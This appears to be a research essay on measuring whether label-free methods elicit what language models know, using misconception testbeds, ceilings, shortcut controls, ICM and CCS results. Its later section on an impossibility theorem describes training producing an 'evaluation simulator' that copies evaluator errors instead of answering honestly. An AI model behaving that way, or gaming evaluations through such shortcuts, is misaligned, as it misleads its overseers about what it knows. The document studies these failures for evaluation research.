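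The tester fine-tunes the model on 200 of the statements and tests it on the rest. Every training label is the opposite of what most people would say, so the model learns to predict the popular answer and reverse it. For the statement about learning styles, it predicts that most people would say "true" and answers "false". It scores 97% because it is right whenever it predicts the popular answer correctly. The tester would conclude that the model had nearly all the expert answers and that ordinary questions had failed to elicit them. Balancing the true and false labels does not prevent this, nor does keeping all items about one belief on the same side of the split.

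Language models have the information they need to learn this rule. In 2021, the largest models tested on *TruthfulQA* were generally the least truthful, as one would expect of models that imitate human text. Some evidence also suggests that models represent what people believe separately from what is true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a probe for what people of a past era believed was nearly perpendicular to a probe for truth. A probe trained on a testbed of misconceptions could therefore use the model's information about beliefs, with the sign reversed, and ignore its information about truth. The 2026 paper cautions that its truth probe may partly track how likely a statement sounds.

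Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider something like the human simulator a natural but undesirable outcome of training. Golden labels on a lay–expert testbed penalise such a system on every item, but they also reward a system that always gives the opposite of the lay answer.

### Items on which the public is right

The remedy is to add items on which the popular answer is correct. Let $r$ be the rate at which a method predicts public opinion correctly, and $w$ the share of test items on which the public is wrong. A method that always inverts public opinion scores

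$$w\,r + (1-w)(1-r).$$

With $r = 0.97$, the score is 97% when the public is wrong on every item, 78% when it is wrong on four-fifths of them, and 50% when it is wrong on half. The table compares this method with others. In the last three rows, the model knows 60% of the expert answers to each kind of item.

| What the method does | Public wrong | Public right | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverts public opinion | 97% | 3% | 50% |
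| Repeats public opinion | 3% | 97% | 50% |
| Uses the known answers and guesses the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Uses the known answers and otherwise inverts public opinion | 99% | 61% | 80% |
| Uses the known answers and otherwise repeats public opinion | 61% | 99% | 80% |

On the equal mix, inverting or repeating public opinion gains no more than guessing. The tester can therefore estimate the share of known answers in each of the last three rows as 2 × 0.80 − 1 = 0.60. This assumes the model knows as many answers on which experts and the public agree as answers on which they differ. That may be wrong, because shared answers probably appear more often in text. The tester should report the two scores separately as well as their average.

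The training set needs the same mix of items the public gets right and items it gets wrong. If the public is wrong on every training item but right on half the test items, a method may learn to invert public opinion and score 50% on the test, even though the model has the expert answers. The ceiling would then be too low.

The items the public gets right should also resemble the ones it gets wrong. If the public is right only on obvious questions, a method can learn to trust public opinion on those and invert it on the others. It is better to choose claims that divide the public to a similar degree. For example, if about 70% of people get the misconceptions wrong, about 70% should get the other items right.

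Canavan and colleagues achieved this kind of balance by random assignment. They paired a correct and an incorrect solution to each mathematics problem, then had a character in the prompt agree with one of the two at random. A model would therefore gain nothing on average by following or opposing the character's opinion. The opinion still lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points for most methods. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. A tester cannot assign public opinion at random, so balancing a lay–expert testbed means searching for suitable questions.

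Another option is to use only obvious claims as golden examples. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave models labeled examples that were plainly true or plainly false, such as the claim that the Renaissance began in Japan, then tested the models on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A model could score well on the test items by inverting public opinion, but nothing in the examples favors this strategy, because the claims that sound true are true. A high score on this test is therefore better evidence of knowledge than a high score after training on misconceptions.

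A low score is harder to interpret. Wen and colleagues tested copies of the same models saved at many points during training, and performance repeatedly rose and fell. On another of their tests, which used arithmetic problems, a model with 32 billion parameters went from 81% to 0% and back to about 82% within a small part of its training. The model probably didn't lose the ability to do arithmetic and relearn it that quickly. If the same happens with misconceptions, a low score from one saved copy may reflect failed elicitation.

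### Why two options are weak evidence

Many lay–expert items offer only the expert answer and the popular one. A model can answer these correctly by rejecting the popular answer, even if it could not have named the expert one. This matters little when the expert answer is simply that the popular claim is false, for example that learning styles do not affect results. It matters more when experts hold a specific alternative view, because a model may have learned that economists reject a popular account of trade without learning what they believe instead.

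Additional wrong options make the test harder to pass in this way. If a model rules out the popular answer and guesses among the others, its expected score with $m$ options is

$$\frac{1}{m-1}.$$

When the popular answer is wrong, a model that rejects it and guesses among the others will score on average 100% with two options, 50% with three, 33% with four and 25% with five. A model that avoids the popular answer but spreads its choices evenly over the others has probably learned only to reject that answer.

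The extra options must be plausible and differ from each other in meaning. For a question about the effect of matching lessons to learning styles, they could include "it helps only younger children" and "it lowers results by narrowing what students practise". An absurd option adds nothing, because the model can reject it as easily as the popular answer.

TruthfulQA shows how extra options can make a test easier. Its original multiple-choice version had one correct answer and four or five wrong ones per question, and some of the wrong answers paraphrased each other. A model that saw all the options together could often find the correct answer by picking the one that stood out. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) describes a simple decision procedure that could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the questions.

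In response, Lin, Chua and Evans (2025) released a two-option version, described in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. They chose the wrong answer by hand to express the popular falsehood, and matched its length and format to the correct answer where possible. Nearly all models scored higher on the new version, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign that models had not been exploiting the extra options. But guessing alone yields 50% with two options and 17–20% with five or six, so a higher score was likely either way.

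A model can still do well on the new version without seeing the questions. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model to choose between the two answers alone, and it chose correctly 83% of the time. Some of this accuracy may reflect real knowledge, since a model can identify as false the claim that swallowed watermelon seeds grow in the stomach without reading the question. The result shows only that a model can score high without understanding the question.

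Wrong options written by a language model can add clues to the correct answer. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, used GPT-4 Turbo to increase the options per question from four to ten. Without seeing the questions, Chandak and colleagues' classifier scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%.

The proposed remedy is to hide the answer options. The model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it matches a reference answer. On a lay–expert testbed, this works best when the expert answer does more than deny a popular belief. A model can answer "no, that is a myth" to any question about such a belief, but that reply doesn't explain how a less productive country gains from trade.

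### Surface cues in the answers

A classifier can also exploit the style of the answers. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, measured this in the two-option version of TruthfulQA with six features that contain no information about the subject:

- whether the answer opens with a negation, such as "no" or "nothing"
- the number of negations
- the frequency of hedging words, such as "probably"
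- the number of words
- the average length of the words
- the share of the words that are different from each other

A logistic regression trained on these features labeled each of the 1,580 answers as correct or incorrect, with both answers to a question kept on the same side of the split. It was right 68.9% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.715. Negation mattered most. Without the two negation features, the AUROC fell to 0.592. The project page for *Judging by the Cover* reports that 25% of the correct answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the incorrect ones. The word "nothing" appears in 61 correct answers and no incorrect ones.

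This cue is close to the rule of inverting public opinion. People often believe that something will happen, such as bad luck after breaking a mirror, and the correct answer is often that nothing happens. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that negation is often appropriate in answers about misconceptions. The cue is still a problem for a ceiling, because a model can raise its score by denying every claim.

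### Cleaning the questions

Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs of answers that did most to make the cues useful. For each pair $i$, they calculated

$$b_i = \sum_{f=1}^{6} |\beta_f|\,|\Delta z_{i,f}|\;\mathbb{1}\!\left[\Delta z_{i,f}\cdot\overline{\Delta z}_f > 0\right].$$

Here $\Delta z_{i,f}$ is the difference between the correct and incorrect answers on feature $f$, in standard deviations, $\overline{\Delta z}_f$ is the average difference across the dataset, and $\beta_f$ is the weight the classifier gives the feature. A feature adds to the score only if the pair differs in the same direction as the dataset average. A pair whose correct answer has more negations than its incorrect one therefore gets a high score, while a pair with the opposite pattern gets nothing for that feature.

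The algorithm removes the pair with the highest score, retrains the classifier and repeats until the AUROC is at most 0.53. It then restores any pair that does not push the AUROC back above this limit. This left 476 of the 790 pairs, on which the classifier had an accuracy of 52.2% and an AUROC of 0.528.

The researchers then tested whether the cues affect classifiers that could have used knowledge instead. They trained logistic regressions on the internal representations of nine language models, once with all of TruthfulQA and once with the cleaned set. These classifiers resemble the probes that testers use as ceilings. The researchers tested them on two sets of 131 questions. One set contained new questions about misconceptions, with the cues reversed. For example, the true answer about juice cleanses plainly stated that healthy organs remove toxins, while the false one began "Nothing cleanses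 accumulated toxins like fresh juice". The other set contained ordinary factual questions with no instructions about style. The table shows the percentage of questions on which four of the nine classifiers, and one that used only the six cues, preferred the true answer.

| Classifier | Reversed cues, full training set | Reversed cues, cleaned | Ordinary questions, full training set | Ordinary questions, cleaned |
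|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7 | 45.0 | 63.4 | 61.1 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7 | 63.4 | 64.1 | 61.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5 | 58.0 | 61.1 | 67.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8 | 57.3 | 61.1 | 58.8 |
| Six cues only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 59.5 | 67.9 |

Several classifiers trained on the full set scored below chance on the reversed questions, so they had evidently learned the cues. Cleaning the training set significantly improved five of the nine classifiers. The smaller size of the cleaned set does not explain the improvement, because training on 476 randomly chosen pairs left Llama's score at about 24%. On the ordinary questions, cleaning made no significant difference to any of the nine.

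Both test sets have weaknesses. A language model wrote the false answers with reversed cues, and some are convoluted. Another model checked 111 of the pairs and judged that the rewriting had changed the false claim in 40, though the researchers verified that every remaining label was correct. The ordinary questions also contain cues. After cleaning, the classifier that used only the six cues did better on them than all nine classifiers based on language models, so a score of 60–67% on these questions is poor evidence of knowledge.

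Cleaning can also change what a benchmark covers. It kept 78 of the 100 pairs in the category "Misconceptions" but only six of 19 in psychology and three of 16 in nutrition, both of which suit a lay–expert testbed. A tester who is still writing the items can avoid this loss by giving both answers the same form, such as "matching lessons to learning styles raises test results" and "matching lessons to learning styles leaves test results unchanged". A tester can also rewrite existing answers, but someone then has to check the new wording. The cleaned set may still contain cues that the six features do not measure.

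### Labels hidden in consistency rules

Some label-free methods also get information from rules that require answers to be consistent. For example, if two solutions to a math problem give different numbers, at most one can be right. A program can enforce this rule by comparing the numbers, without being given the correct answer.

In TruthfulQA, each question comes with several candidate answers, and the method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* has to label each one true or false. The method required two answers to the same question to receive the same label if their golden labels matched, and opposite labels otherwise. This rule revealed which answers belonged in the same group, though not which group was true. Shrivastava and colleagues used the same rule to keep their results comparable, and explained how it leaks information.

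One example question asks for the biggest city in Europe that does not host the national government. Four of the answers, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, have the same golden label. Suppose a model is certain that London is a capital but unsure about Saint Petersburg. If it judges the answers separately, it may accept Saint Petersburg. But the rule requires the same label, true or false, for all four. Because London is clearly wrong, the method can reject Saint Petersburg too, without the model knowing anything more about it. The four answers also contradict each other, so even a model that knew nothing about the cities would rate it unlikely that all four are true.

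The leak also works in the other direction. In Shrivastava and colleagues' version, the program finds the answer that the model rates most likely to be true and, if that answer's score is positive, accepts every answer in the same group and rejects the rest. One recognised correct answer therefore determines the labels of all the others. A mistake spreads in the same way, so the rule does not guarantee a high score. After this kind of rule had made the model's zero-shot answers consistent, fine-tuning on them almost matched fine-tuning on golden labels on GSM8K and Alpaca, but not on TruthfulQA. The researchers do not report how much the leak contributed.

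A ceiling has the same problem if the tester applies such groups to its answers. When an item has one expert answer and one popular answer, the rule that exactly one is correct adds no information beyond the format. The problem arises when an item has several wrong answers or several wordings of each answer. Someone who has not seen the labels should then decide, from the text of the answers alone, which ones can be true together.

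### Controls for the question set

A text-only classifier measures how much of a ceiling's score style can explain. The tester trains it on the same items and golden labels as the ceiling, but gives it only features such as length and negation. A second simple classifier uses only the share of the public that holds each answer, taken from surveys or from the model's own predictions of public opinion. If the ceiling is 84% and the second classifier scores 82%, the ceiling is almost no evidence that the model has the expert answers. The model may still have them, as well as a rule for predicting them from public opinion.

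Retraining a classifier on shuffled labels shows what scores chance and mistakes in the procedure can produce. Namjoo and colleagues randomly swapped the labels within pairs 10,000 times and retrained their classifier each time, and the average AUROC was about 0.50. With the real labels, the classifier scored 0.715 on the original TruthfulQA, far above the usual range for shuffled labels. It scored 0.528 on the cleaned set, and about 5% of the shuffled versions of that set did as well.

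The tester can check a probe for leaked test labels by shuffling its training labels and scoring it on the real test labels. Over many repetitions, its average score should be close to chance. A higher average means information about the test labels is affecting the score, for example because the tester picked the best of 32 layers after seeing the test results. This differs from a control task, which checks whether a probe can memorise invented labels. Shuffling cannot detect whether a probe relies on surface cues or on inverting public opinion, because it also breaks the connection between these and the training labels.

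Balancing the items is the main protection against inversion. The tester should include equal numbers of items on which the public is right and wrong. Within each group, the tester should also balance true and false labels, and do the same for statements with and without a negation. Otherwise a method might still learn, for example, that popular beliefs without a "not" are false.

Splitting training and test questions by topic guards against facts learned in training and patterns specific to one subject, but not against inversion, which works in every subject where the public is always wrong. For example, *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) reports that an assistant's share of truthful replies to new questions rose from 39% to 74% after fine-tuning on correct answers from TruthfulQA. The improvement was nearly as large in categories left out of training.

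The paper interprets this as evidence that the model had learned to imitate truthful people. The researchers also tested the model on another collection of misconceptions to check that it was not using a pattern specific to TruthfulQA. But a model that had learned to deny popular beliefs would probably do well there too. The paper notes that "no" is often the correct answer in TruthfulQA. Training on some topics and testing on others distinguishes the two explanations only if the test topics include popular beliefs that are true.

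## Comparing a label-free method with its ceilings

Once a ceiling has survived these controls, a tester can use it to judge a label-free method. The usual summary is the gap recovered. If $m$ is the method's score, $b$ the baseline and $c$ the ceiling, the gap recovered is

$$G = \frac{m - b}{c - b}.$$

If the baseline is 50% and the ceiling is 85%, a method that scores 60% has recovered 10 of the 35 points between them, or 29%. This fraction is 0 if the method does no better than the baseline and 1 if it matches the golden-label ceiling.

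The result depends on the baseline. If the model already scores 57% when given examples with random labels, the same method recovers only 3 of the remaining 28 points, or 11%. The tester should therefore report all the scores as well as the ratio.

A single score for the whole testbed can also hide the most important failure, which is that a method simply repeats public opinion. On a balanced set, such a method scores about 50%, which looks like guessing. If the baseline is 40%, the ceiling 85% and the method 3% on only the items where the public is wrong, the gap recovered is −82%, which suggests that the method has found the popular answers.

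### Patterns of scores

The table lists combinations of scores that a tester might see on a balanced set. The scores are invented, with a baseline of 50%.

| Pattern | Ceiling | Method | Most natural explanation | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling high, method low | 85% | 58% | The model holds expert answers that the method does not bring out | The golden labels taught the model the answers or a shortcut |
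| Both low | 56% | 54% | The model lacks the expert answers | The model needs to reason first, or holds the answers in a form that neither method reaches |
| Both high | 85% | 82% | The method brings out nearly as much as golden labels do | Both scores rely on the same cue in the wording |
| Ceilings disagree | 64% few-shot, 84% fine-tuned | 62% | Few-shot prompting underestimates the model | Fine-tuning taught the model something |
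| Method above ceiling | 74% | 80% | The ceiling underestimates the model | Chance, or leaked information about the labels |

When the label-free method and its golden-label ceiling both score low, the result is not evidence against the method, because golden labels did not help either. It is only weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, as with any failed test.

When ceilings disagree, the best estimate is the highest one that passes the controls, not the average, because one success can show that a model holds an answer. In the table's example, the tester would first check whether fine-tuning gives a much smaller model a similar boost. If it does, the few-shot score of 64% may be more accurate. In cases where few-shot prompting scores higher than fine-tuning, the fine-tuning may have damaged the model's knowledge.

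A label-free method can beat its ceiling when the labels used to set that ceiling are poor. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, fine-tuning on the method's own labels gave 68.0% accuracy on the ranked replies in Alpaca, compared with 65.5% for human labels. Each human training label came from one person, while the test labels came from a majority vote of four, so the human labels were a noisy version of the target and not a true ceiling. Labels from a stronger model are also a poor substitute for golden labels. On TruthfulQA, fine-tuning on labels from GPT-4o gave 81.9% accuracy, about ten points less than fine-tuning on golden labels.

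### Internal coherence maximization

The method in that paper is internal coherence maximization, or ICM. It searches for a set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another and that do not contradict each other. For a set $D$ of statements $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it tries to maximise

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, D \setminus \{(x_i, y_i)\}) - I(D).$$

The sum measures how well the model predicts each label when its prompt contains all the other statements and their labels. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one math problem that are both labeled true, and $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Without $I(D)$, the search could score well by giving every statement the same label.

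The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step, the algorithm picks a statement, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if $U$ rises. If $U$ falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, which helps it escape a poor set of labels, but less often as the search goes on. The final labels then serve as prompt examples or fine-tuning data, just as golden labels would.

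The next table compares ICM with golden labels on three tasks. It also includes contrast-consistent search (CCS), an older method that trains a probe without labels. The baselines are approximate.

| Task | No examples | CCS | ICM | Golden labels | Gap recovered by ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K solutions | 48% | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% | 96% |
| TruthfulQA answers | 60% | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% | 97% |
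| Gender of a blog's author | 65% | – | 79.7% | 80.5% | 95% |

The TruthfulQA result is the most relevant to a lay–expert testbed but the least secure, because the rule that kept answers consistent used the golden labels. On TruthfulQA, ICM nearly matched golden labels with a 70-billion-parameter model but did moderately worse than golden labels with an 8-billion-parameter model.

The gender task tests whether a label-free method can do better than the people who would otherwise supply the labels. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model has to pick the one more likely to be the man's. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time on 100 test pairs, while ICM reached about 80%. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels brought out much less of its ability than ICM did.

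A high ceiling and a low method score do not always mean that elicitation failed. In the paper's test with poems about the sun, ICM could only guess at the researchers' private preference. A model given the golden labels could learn from a handful of examples to look for the word "sun". The ceiling would then be high and ICM would recover none of the gap, even though the model had no knowledge of the preference to elicit.

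ICM's labels produced better results than golden labels with random errors added to match ICM's accuracy. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task. On a lay–expert testbed, that would be a reason to check which items the method gets wrong, since its errors may follow popular belief.

The formula does not favour the truth over popular belief. Suppose a testbed has 100 statements, and expert and popular opinion are opposed on every one. If the expert labels contain no contradictions, their opposites will often contain none either, so the choice depends on the sum. Suppose the model gives each popular label a probability of 0.9 when the prompt contains the other popular labels, and each expert label 0.8 when it contains the other expert labels. The log-probabilities then sum to −10.5 for the popular labels and −22.3 for the expert ones, so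 ICM would choose the popular labels and score 0%. But the model predicts every expert answer correctly when the prompt contains the others, so a few-shot ceiling could be close to 100%.

### A gap of three points

The gap recovered becomes unreliable when the baseline is close to the ceiling. When Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the gender task in 2026, they scored about 75% without examples and about 78% with many golden examples, compared with about 65% and 80% in the earlier paper. The gap had shrunk from 15 points to three. They are not sure why, but suggest that the prompt format may be part of the reason.

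A method that scores 77% recovers 80% of the gap with the original figures and 67% with the new ones. If its score falls by one point, those shares drop to 73% and 33%. Chance alone can change a score by that much. On a test of 1,000 questions, an accuracy of 78% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is 9% of the original gap but 44% of the new one.

The new scores also change the diagnosis. They suggest that a plain question brought out nearly all of the model's ability, whereas the original scores suggested that it failed to bring out a considerable part. The model still outperforms people, beating their score of 60% even without examples.

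A tester can guard against this by trying several prompts for the baseline and using the best one, chosen on separate development questions. The tester can also resample the test questions many times and recalculate $m$, $b$, $c$ and the ratio for each sample. If the ratio ranges from 20% to 110%, the test is too small to support any claim about how much the method recovers. When the gap is only a few points, it is better to report the raw scores alone.

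Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM, even though they used the published code and confirmed their settings with its developers. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then dropped to about 46% before the program had labeled all 256 examples. On the gender task, accuracy peaked at about 65% and gradually fell to 60%. Stopping at the peak would have given better results, but finding the peak requires golden labels, which a label-free method is not supposed to have.

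Much simpler methods did well on the same datasets. In bootstrapping, the model labels some examples without help, then labels others with those labels in its prompt, and so on. With contradictions also removed after each round, bootstrapping recovered 83–100% of the gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many golden ones. The researchers conclude that recovering most of the gap on such datasets "is not a very high bar". The datasets favoured label-free methods because about half the training statements were true and no other feature was more prominent to the model than the truth.

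### Features more prominent than truth

Label-free probes can fail because they search for consistency, and features other than truth can be consistent too. CCS takes contrast pairs and searches the activations for a direction that gives the two copies of a statement confident and opposite scores. A probe for truth would meet this requirement, but so would a probe for whether most people agree with the statement. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that arbitrary features can meet it. In their experiments, label-free methods seemed to find whatever feature was most prominent in the activations.

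In 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1 8B. In their mathematics test, a professor's opinion that supported one of the two solutions at random lowered most methods' scores by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation and changes of tense did much less harm. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is the most prominent of the three cues to the model, so a method without labels is more likely to pick it up.

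A drop of ten points understates how often the professor's opinion decided the answer, because the professor was right half the time. Suppose a method is normally 80% accurate and follows the professor on a share $s$ of the problems. Its accuracy becomes

$$0.8(1-s) + 0.5s,$$

so a drop of ten points means that it followed the professor on a third of them. If the professor had always been wrong, as the public is on many lay–expert testbeds, following the professor equally often would have lowered accuracy to 53%.

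The ceilings normally show whether such a drop is an elicitation failure. If the score with golden labels stays the same when the cue is present, the model still has the knowledge it needs and the label-free method has failed to elicit it. Canavan and colleagues ran both a few-shot ceiling and a probe ceiling, but in their written analysis they report the drops for most methods together and do not discuss whether the ceilings dropped too.

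For the added cues, the diagnosis doesn't depend on the ceilings. The problems, solutions and model parameters were the same with and without the professor, so a method's score without the cue already shows that the model could do the task. The points lost with the cue therefore reflect failed elicitation. If the ceilings fell too, they had also become poor estimates of what the model knows.

The same reasoning does not work for LIAR, a set of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Most methods sorted these statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked for factual correctness, which is uncorrelated with leaning in this set. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method correctly followed the political labels.

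LIAR has no version without politics to compare this with. A model can often tell a statement's political leaning from its wording, but to judge whether a claim about a state budget is correct, it has to know something about the budget, and a model with eight billion parameters may not. A low ceiling for correctness would suggest that the model lacks the knowledge, and that the methods sorted the statements by politics partly because they had little else to use. If the ceiling were high, LIAR would be a clear case of failed elicitation.

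Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most, and researchers often use the first of these as a probe. Canavan and colleagues instead combined the scores from the first 128 or 256 directions, hoping that at least one would track the truth. These combinations were the only methods whose answers on LIAR matched factual correctness better than they matched politics.

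The same combinations did not help with the news-site comments. Like most methods, they judged toxicity there instead of sexual explicitness. Bootstrapping was the exception. Without golden labels, a tester would not have known which method to trust on either dataset. The researchers call this the danger of silent failure, because people would use label-free methods precisely where nobody can check the answers.

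### Golden labels inside label-free methods

Label-free probes often use a little information from the ground-truth labels. CCS and PCA find a direction but do not determine which end of it means "true". Canavan and colleagues followed earlier work in choosing the end with the higher AUROC, and the comparison of CCS with ICM likewise used the more accurate end. This choice uses only one bit of label information, which does little harm on most datasets.

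On a lay–expert testbed where the public is always wrong, using the golden labels to choose a probe's direction can determine the result. Suppose a probe has found public opinion. It ranks the answers almost exactly backwards, so reversing it gives a nearly perfect score. The gap recovered would be close to 100%, although the method found the popular answers and the golden labels turned them into expert ones. The tester can avoid this by choosing the direction with unrelated facts on which experts and the public agree, such as the capital of France. Including items on which the public is right also exposes the problem.

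### Ceilings from unrelated tasks

Golden labels from an unrelated task can provide a ceiling and are less likely to teach the model anything about the task being tested. Canavan and colleagues trained one probe only on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then tested it on sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. The labels contain no information about malicious software, yet with Llama 3.1 70B the probe separated safe from malicious sequences with an AUROC of 0.87.

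No label-free method exceeded 0.75 when 99% or all of its training sequences were safe. The comparison is strong evidence of failed elicitation, because the information was clearly present in the activations and the number statements could not have supplied it. However, the probe might have picked up a difference between the sequences other than danger. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a post about the same experiments, the researchers say that features such as length lowered the label-free scores even when half the sequences were safe.

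With the eight-billion-parameter model, the probe trained on numbers reached only 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 if half its training sequences were safe. A ceiling from an unrelated task can therefore be too low, so the tester should use it alongside the ordinary ceilings. If a probe identifies the expert answers on learning styles and trade in a lay–expert testbed, that is better evidence of knowledge when the probe was trained on number statements than when it was trained on other myths.

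The results also matter for choosing which items to give a label-free method. A collection of misconceptions contains mostly false statements, and a method designed for an equal mix of true and false ones may handle it badly, though the evidence is mixed. On the mathematics problems, CCS and PCA did about as well or better when all the training solutions were wrong, but significantly worse when all were right.

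### The impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues prove a limit on what correct labels can guarantee. They consider an AI system that answers questions and an evaluator who rewards answers that match the evaluator's own best guess. The system is honest if it always gives the answer it considers most probable. It is an evaluation simulator, a more general form of the human simulator, if it gives the answer the evaluator would consider correct.

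Their main theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The evaluator makes no mistakes in the situations used for training.
- The evaluator does make mistakes in some other situation.
- The training is indifferent between systems that perform optimally in the training situations, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

Under these assumptions, training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare two goals. Let $a$ be the system's answer, $y$ the answer that is most probably true given what the system can observe, and $e$ the evaluator's judgement. The goals are

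$$U = \mathbb{1}[a = y] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tilde U = \mathbb{1}[a = e].$$

In training, $y$ and $e$ are always the same, so the same behaviour is best under both goals. A system that pursues $\tilde U$ everywhere therefore performs optimally in training, and its behaviour there gives the developers no reason to reject it. When the evaluator later makes a mistake, the system repeats it.

The theorem relies heavily on the assumption of indifference. If training could produce any system that performs optimally, and the simulator is one of them, it follows almost immediately that training could produce the simulator. Real training favours some solutions over others, and the theorem gives no probability for either outcome. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which may not be true of an advanced system.

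A related theorem covers an evaluator who makes mistakes during training. If the system can learn to predict these mistakes, then under some technical conditions every optimal system is an evaluation simulator. For example, if the public labels the training items, an optimal system will call learning styles a fact even if it holds the expert answer.

The theorems concern training on feedback about a system's behaviour, so they apply most directly to a ceiling from fine-tuning on golden labels. On a lay–expert testbed, the experts are the evaluators, and the testbed treats their answers as correct. An honest system that knows the answers would give the same replies as one that simulates the experts, so the ceiling can still measure how many expert answers the model holds. But a high ceiling does not show that the model would be honest about questions the experts get wrong.

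A label-free method receives no feedback from an evaluator, so the theorems do not cover it. But it faces a similar ambiguity, because the truth and expert opinion fit the testbed equally well. If such a method recovers 95% of the gap, and the controls rule out shortcuts, it has favoured the expert answers over the popular ones. The testbed cannot show which answer the method would favour if the model knew something the experts did not.

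## Choosing the questions a model knows

A ceiling is an average over many questions. If a fine-tuned model scores 80% on a lay–expert testbed, a tester can estimate how many expert answers the model has learned, but not which ones. To find out whether a label-free method fails on questions the model could have answered, the tester needs to judge each question separately. A known-item filter does this by keeping only the questions whose expert answers the model seems to have learned. If the filter keeps the question about learning styles and the method still gives the popular answer, missing knowledge is an unlikely explanation.

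### Out-of-fold scoring

A probe or fine-tuned model gives unreliable results on the questions used to train it. One layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 numbers per token, so a probe on that layer has 4,096 weights. With only 400 training items, some setting of those weights will usually fit every label, even if the labels are random. If the tester then used the probe to score the same 400 items, the model would seem to know them all. In their study of hidden knowledge, Gekhman and colleagues therefore assume in their definition that a scoring method was not trained on the fact it scores.

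Out-of-fold scoring meets this condition without giving up any items. The tester divides the testbed into parts called folds, for example five, and keeps all items about one belief in the same fold. The tester trains a probe on four folds and uses it to score the fifth, then repeats this with a new probe for each fold, so that every item is scored by a probe that was not trained on it. With 400 items, each probe is trained on 320 and scores 80. Fine-tuning works the same way, with five copies of the model. For few-shot prompting, the tester only has to leave examples about the belief being tested out of the prompt.

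The tester must also choose the layer, the length of training and the pass threshold without looking at the held-out fold. Each of the five probes needs its own threshold, because their scales may differ and a score of 0.6 from one can mean the same as 0.5 from another.

Very small folds can bias the verdicts. Suppose the tester leaves out one item at a time from a set of 200 true and 200 false statements. When the left-out statement is true, the training set has 199 true statements and 200 false ones, so a method that has learned only to give the more common label will answer "false". It will likewise answer "true" when the left-out statement is false, and so be wrong on every item. Keeping the labels balanced within each fold avoids this.

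### The correction for guessing

Some passes will be luck. Let $k$ be the share of items the model knows, $g$ the guess rate (the chance of a correct answer without the knowledge) and $a$ the accuracy. If the model always answers correctly when it knows the answer, then

$$a = k + (1-k)\,g, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{a-g}{1-g}.$$

A model with 80% accuracy whose guesses are right half the time knows 60% of the items. It guesses on the other 40% and gets half of them right, so lucky guesses make up 20% of the testbed and a quarter of the correct answers.

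Exams use an equivalent rule. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of reasoning in microeconomics, gives a model one point for a correct answer and subtracts $1/(m-1)$ points for a wrong one, where $m$ is the number of options. With two options, 80 correct and 20 wrong answers give 80 − 20 = 60 points out of 100, the same result as the formula above.

The exam rule assumes that a model without the answer picks each option equally often, which is doubtful for language models. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) found that simple classifiers could predict the correct answers in many multiple-choice benchmarks from single words and pairs of words in the prompt. A model that uses such cues has a guess rate above chance. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, analysed 189 models' answers to questions from 14 benchmarks. They predicted new answers better when they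 considered which wrong option a model had chosen, so models' errors are not spread evenly either.

On a lay–expert testbed, popular belief is the most obvious influence on a guess. Suppose a model that doesn't know the expert answer gives the popular one 80% of the time. On items where the public is wrong, its guesses are right 20% of the time, so an accuracy of 80% implies that it knows 75% of the items, not the 60% that a 50% guess rate would imply. About 6% of its correct answers are lucky guesses. On items where the public is right, its guesses are right 80% of the time, so an accuracy of 80% is no evidence of knowledge. A model that knew 75% of these items would score 95%. The tester should therefore apply the correction to the two kinds of item separately.

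The guess rate also depends on the method. It was 20% for ordinary prompting, but for a ceiling that has learned to invert public opinion, it is close to 100% on items where the public is wrong.

The correction also magnifies sampling error. On 400 items, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of two percentage points. With a guess rate of 50%, the estimated share of known items has a standard error of four percentage points.

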